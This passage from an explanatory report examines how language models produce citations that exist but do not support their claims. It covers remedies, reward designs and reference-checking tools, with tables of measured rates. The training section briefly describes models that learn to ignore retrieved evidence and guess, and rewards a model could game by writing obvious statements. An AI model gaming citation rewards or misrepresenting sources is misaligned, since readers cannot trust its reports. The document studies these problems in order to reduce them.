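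The age of the models is another problem. *When Technology Outruns Science*, a 2026 survey of 1,845 publications that compare language models, found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online, and that 68.7% of the publications from 2026 tested a model at least a year old. Two papers from the same month may therefore describe models from different generations. Xu and colleagues and Agnoli and colleagues published within about two months of collecting their data, so age matters less for their results. HalluHard was also published quickly, but the two models it tested with web search are now about a year old.

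The results are more consistent in direction than in size. In HalluHard, Wiki Education's articles and Xu and colleagues' overviews, unsupported claims clearly outnumbered missing or faulty sources. Those studies used, respectively, an automatic judge with document search, human reviewers and a different language model, so a flaw in one judge can't explain the pattern. The studies that didn't measure both problems still found many unsupported claims in systems that work from real documents.

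There is much less evidence about whether content grounding is improving. Liu and colleagues' citation precision of 74.5% in 2023 can't be compared directly with Agnoli and colleagues' corrected 56.7% in 2026, because the two studies used different products, questions and judges. Of these studies, only Oumi's comparison of Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 follows a single product over time, and it found that support had worsened. A better test would run HalluHard's seed questions on successive models with web search, keep the judge fixed and have people check a sample of its verdicts for each model.

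## What reduces unsupported claims when the sources are real?

The largest measured gains come from giving a model the relevant text and then checking each claim against it. Quoting sources exactly makes errors easier to spot but doesn't prevent most of them, and training a model only to answer correctly seems to leave its citations unchanged. Most of the evidence comes from systems HalluHard didn't test, so it shows which remedies are promising but not how far they would lower HalluHard's failure rates.

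### Reading the full text

A model doesn't have to guess what a source says beyond the search snippet if software opens the page or converts the PDF to text and finds the relevant passage. This mainly improves content grounding, because search alone usually gets the reference right.

Fan and colleagues expect models to make fewer errors in detailed, cited claims if they read the sources faithfully and use more computation per answer. They varied only the computation, on legal questions without web search. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% without thinking to 25.7% at the highest setting, although the medium setting did worse than the low one. Claude Opus 4.5's rate barely changed, from 46.2% at the low setting to 44.8% at the high one.

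Chaganti's experiment is still the clearest controlled test of giving a model more text from its sources. Longer extracts raised a small model's share of supported claims from 45% to 58%. *Verifiable by Construction* suggests how well stronger models can do when they have the right text. The researchers gave 14 models the relevant sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, then asked 222 questions based on them. According to an automatic judge, the sections fully supported at least 92.7% of GPT-5.4's claims and 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's.

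Those rates are far better than HalluHard's, but the researchers deliberately made the task easier by choosing questions answerable from the guidelines. They also didn't compare full text with snippets, so the full text may account for only part of the difference.

### Quoting before writing

A model can choose an exact passage first and then write only what that passage supports. If it writes the claim first, it may then pick a quotation that only roughly fits. *Attribute First, then Generate*, a 2024 paper by Slobodkin and colleagues, describes this approach.

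*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) introduced GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that paired its answers with quotations. The model generated the answer and the quotation as a single string. During the quotation, the software allowed only text that appeared word for word in the retrieved documents. Human raters then judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

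Anthropic's Citations feature is a current system similar to GopherCite. It links statements in Claude's answer to exact passages in documents that a developer supplies. Systems like these can guarantee that the quoted passage exists, which meets most of the requirements of reference grounding, but not that the passage supports the claim.

*Verifiable by Construction* measured this gap. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim, and the judge then decided whether the quotation alone supported the whole claim:

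| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | Claims supported after a second search of the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |

Almost all the failures were partial. Claude Opus 5 tended to write longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences need more evidence, but it also did worse on sentences of similar length. A prompt requiring quotations to support every point improved most models to some degree, but a gap remained.

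Choosing the right passage is a separate problem. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) scored how closely models' quotations matched the passages marked as correct, from 0 to 100. On general-knowledge questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 12.8 when a prompt asked for exact quotations. It scored 55.1 when software permitted only exact text, and 61.9 when software replaced each inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document.

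The same replacement lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 12B on biomedical questions from 28.8 to 20.9, so it isn't a dependable fix. Even a high score means only that the model quoted the expected passage, which may not fully support the claim beside it.

In both studies, the models wrote each claim before its quotation. Neither study therefore measures the benefit of choosing the quotation first.

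A quotation helps the reader even when it doesn't fully support the claim. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of evidence-based text generation, notes that quotations let users identify the supporting passage. A doctor who sees a dose in the claim but not in the quotation knows to check the dose.

### Checking and revising the draft

Another approach lets the model write freely and checks the draft afterwards. A second pass splits the draft into claims, retrieves evidence for each and checks whether the evidence supports the claim. If it doesn't, the system can find a better passage, change the claim or delete it.

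RARR, a 2022 system, established this pattern. It generated questions about a draft, searched for evidence and edited statements that conflicted with what it found, while changing the rest as little as possible.

Some later methods change only the citations. *VeriCite* (2025) describes methods that first write an answer, then match its text to retrieved passages and insert citations. FirstPrinciples, a research organisation, has a pipeline that checks whether each source exists and then whether it supports the claim. If the source doesn't support the claim, the pipeline can search for a replacement.

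A system can fix an unsupported claim by keeping the claim and replacing its source. This is appropriate if the model had the fact right but cited the wrong page. But a search for sources that agree with the claim will tend to miss ones that disagree, so the system should also look for contrary evidence before it keeps the claim.

The last column of the table above gives the best measured effect of searching again. For Claude Opus 5's partially supported claims, a judge searched the sections the model had read for the missing evidence. The share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. This improved the citations for claims already consistent with the guidelines but did not correct any false claims.

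The best result for removing wrong claims comes from the experiment in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, where separate checks of each paper caught most of the wrong claims and kept nearly all the correct ones. When one passage settles a cited fact, checking it should be easier than comparing a proposal with published papers, but it should be harder when the evidence is spread across a long document.

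Checking the draft can reduce both invented references and unsupported claims, because the checker can look up each reference and read the source. The checker can still miss errors if it shares the writer's weaknesses, such as limited access to the full text.

### Training for supported citations

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, a wrong citation does not lower it.

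Khan and Bhuyan measured how often three search agents trained in this way attached citations after the fact, and compared them with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they were built from. For one agent, Search-R1, the rate changed by between −1.2 and +4.3 percentage points across four datasets, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that a model trained with such rewards can also learn to retrieve evidence, then ignore it and guess from memory.

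Developers can score the citations themselves. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research agent whose training reward includes two relevant parts:

- The *format* part is the share of cited identifiers that match a snippet the system actually retrieved.
- The *support* part uses a language model as judge. A claim earns 1 if its snippets fully support it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation earns 0 if it needed one and 1 if it didn't.

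The format part roughly matches reference grounding, and the support part roughly matches content grounding. The rule for uncited claims also covers statements that HalluHard doesn't check. But the judge compares claims only with snippets, so it may penalize a detail that appears elsewhere in the source.

The exact scoring rule matters. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines similar parts in this formula:

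citation reward = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × format

Under this reward, an answer with perfect formatting and no supported claims still earns 0.4. One judge's instructions also count a claim as fully supported when the snippet supports "most information" in it, so the sentence about SimpleQA, which is right except for "time-sensitive knowledge", could earn full marks. Training on this reward therefore does little to teach a model to remove the last wrong detail from a mostly correct sentence.

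Other projects also reward faithfulness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) adds a score for whether an agent's reasoning stays faithful to the text it retrieved. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks a complex question into smaller facts and rewards the agent for supporting each with a correct citation. Agents trained this way consistently outperformed those trained on final answers alone across several deep search benchmarks. That is encouraging, but performance on these benchmarks doesn't measure the share of claims that their sources support.

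Training can also target the choice of source. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a four-billion-parameter model to find the paper a human author cited in a given passage, and rewards it only when it picks that paper. This training should reduce citations that match the topic but not the claim. However, it doesn't teach the model to describe the paper accurately, and human authors also make citation errors, so their choices are an imperfect training target.

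### Saying less when the evidence is thin

A model can say when the available passage doesn't settle a question, but developers often unintentionally discourage this. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend their earlier argument that tests which score only accuracy reward guessing.

Models can abstain more than they usually do. In Fan and colleagues' experiment with rare and invented facts, GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more often with thinking than without, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. The experiment used short questions, and models abstained far more often on these than in HalluHard's long answers. A model writing a long answer can always add another plausible sentence, so it may rarely have to abstain.

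Abstaining can prevent both reference failures and content failures. Often, however, the model needs only to narrow its claim. *Verifiable by Construction* sorts inadequately supported claims into four types, and Claude Opus 5 had 401 of them:

| Problem | Number | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 347 | The claim says to start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation gives only the dose and the purpose | Cite a passage that gives the starting time, or remove it |
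| Inflated strength | 40 | The guideline says "should" and the claim says "must" | Restore "should" |
| Inflated scope | 9 | A recommendation for people with diabetes becomes one for all patients | Name the group |
| Association turned into cause | 5 | Two things occur together, and the claim says that one causes the other | Write "is associated with" |

A system should search for evidence for unsupported additions before removing them, and narrow the claim only if it finds none. The second search found the missing evidence for 316 of Claude's claims, so many of the details were correct and useful.

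### What checking tools can detect

Looking up a reference in a bibliographic database can show that the paper doesn't exist or that the title, authors, journal or date is wrong. But it can't show whether the paper supports a particular sentence, because the lookup doesn't use that sentence and most records contain at most an abstract.

*CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of citations and a tool for checking them. The tool extracts each reference from a PDF, looks for it among references it has already verified, and then searches the web and downloads the top five results. If these don't confirm the reference, the tool searches scholarly sources such as Google Scholar.

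The paper's full title includes the question "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?", and its abstract says it will assess whether a source supports its claim. But the method it describes compares only title, authors, web address and venue. A correct reference to the SimpleQA paper would pass even if the sentence citing it made a false claim about SimpleQA.

Within this narrower task, the tool performed well. Yuan and colleagues tested it on references from real manuscripts, of which 467 were invented or had wrong details and 2,889 were correct:

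| Checker | Bad references caught | Correct references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 72% | 47% |

The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* repeats the finding that GPT-5.2 flags nearly half of legitimate citations. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of 3,586 citations in Yuan and colleagues' other test set, which they made by altering clean database records. Real reference lists contain abbreviations, typos and missing fields, so a checker that works on tidy records may fail on them. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their tool's language model with strict text matching, most of its warnings were false alarms.

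Even a 3% false alarm rate can make most warnings wrong when bad references are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 references are bad. CiteAudit would catch all 10 at the rate in the table but also flag about 34 correct ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right, and a person would still have to check each one.

Existence checks are easier to run at scale than content checks. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references. Checking whether that many references support the claims they are cited for would require the text of every cited work and a judgment about every citing sentence.

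When a system works from real sources, most of the checking remains after confirming that each cited source exists. FirstPrinciples ran its existence check on 725 citations from 46 reports and flagged 12, of which 10 had only minor errors in their details. The claims attached to the other 713 could still be unsupported.

A citation to the wrong paper can also pass a lookup. In *Agent Skill* (2026), the scientist Stephen Turner describes citing Vicens and Bourne's 2009 paper when he meant their 2007 one. Turner adds every reference to his library by hand, so both entries were real, and only checking the citation against the paper's content could reveal the mistake. He built a citation checker to look for such mix-ups and for claims stronger than their evidence.

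Lawyers face the same choice between tools that only confirm a case exists and tools that also compare the filing with the court's decision. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announces a tool for lawyers who need to verify their work. A lawyer should ask which of these checks any such product performs.

A content check has a blind spot too, because it can't confirm support in a text that it can't open.

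### A two-step check

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) gives an example that a reader can check by hand. He asked Claude to summarise a paper, and the summary incorrectly stated that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27% and that it dated from 2019. Illingworth recognised the errors because he had written the paper with Kirsten Jack.

| Step | Evidence needed | Result |
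|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist as cited? | The journal's page or a database record, with the title, authors and year | The paper exists, but it appeared in 2018 |
| Does the source support the claim? | The full text, especially the methods and results | The study analysed poems from community workshops, did not examine memory and contains no figure of 27% |

HalluHard's judge would fail the claim on both tests for the wrong year alone, but the second error is much more serious. Rewording can't fix the claim, because even the more cautious "Poetry may boost memory" attributes to the paper a subject that the researchers never studied.

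An overstated claim needs a different fix. Suppose the summary had said, with a correct citation to the 2018 paper, that writing poetry improves people's understanding of environmental change. This claim passes the first step, but for the second, the checker needs a passage showing that understanding improved, such as a comparison of participants before and after the workshops.

As Illingworth describes the study, the participants wrote poems about environmental change, and he and Jack analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought. That shows what people understood, but not that writing poetry improved their understanding. A supported version would leave out the improvement and read, "Researchers used poems from workshops with two community groups to study what the participants knew and thought about environmental change."

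### Side effects and costs

An exact quotation can make a paper seem to support a view that it rejects two sentences later. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* couldn't detect this, because it receives only the question, the claim and the quotations. Having the judge also read the surrounding paragraphs would help.

Claims fairly judged "supported" still need different amounts of scrutiny. Sarkar (2026) points out that the verdict can apply to a direct quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction or a deduction that depends on further assumptions. If a system labels all of these "verified", readers can't see those assumptions.

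Strict checking can also remove good claims. Take a draft with 100 cited claims, 30 of them unsupported, and a system that deletes whatever its checker rejects. The second row below uses the error rates from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*. The third uses the approximate rates for GPT-5-mini in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*:

| Checker | Unsupported claims left | Supported claims lost | Failure rate afterwards |
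|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| More balanced | about 4 | about 4 | 6% |
| Stricter | 1 or 2 | about 23 | 3% |

The stricter checker halves the remaining failure rate, but it deletes a third of the supported claims. HalluHard's score would still favour it.

Training could have a similar effect, because DR Tulu's rule gives full marks for support to a sentence that needs no citation. A model could therefore raise this part of its score by writing more obvious statements. Rewards for complete and informative answers can counteract this, and developers should measure both how informative an answer is and how much of it is supported.

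Content checks also take far more work than lookups. CiteAudit checks ten references in 2.3 seconds, while HalluHard's two students needed about an hour per answer. Search fees for HalluHard's judge were only about $0.11 for ten answers, and the language model accounted for the rest of the cost. But the judge would open 15 documents for a single claim if it used every search round and opened three documents in each.

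A checker could save some of this work by reading each source once for all the claims that cite it. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 at its highest thinking setting cited only 920 different sources across 1,477 checked claims, so storing each source could avoid more than a third of the retrievals.
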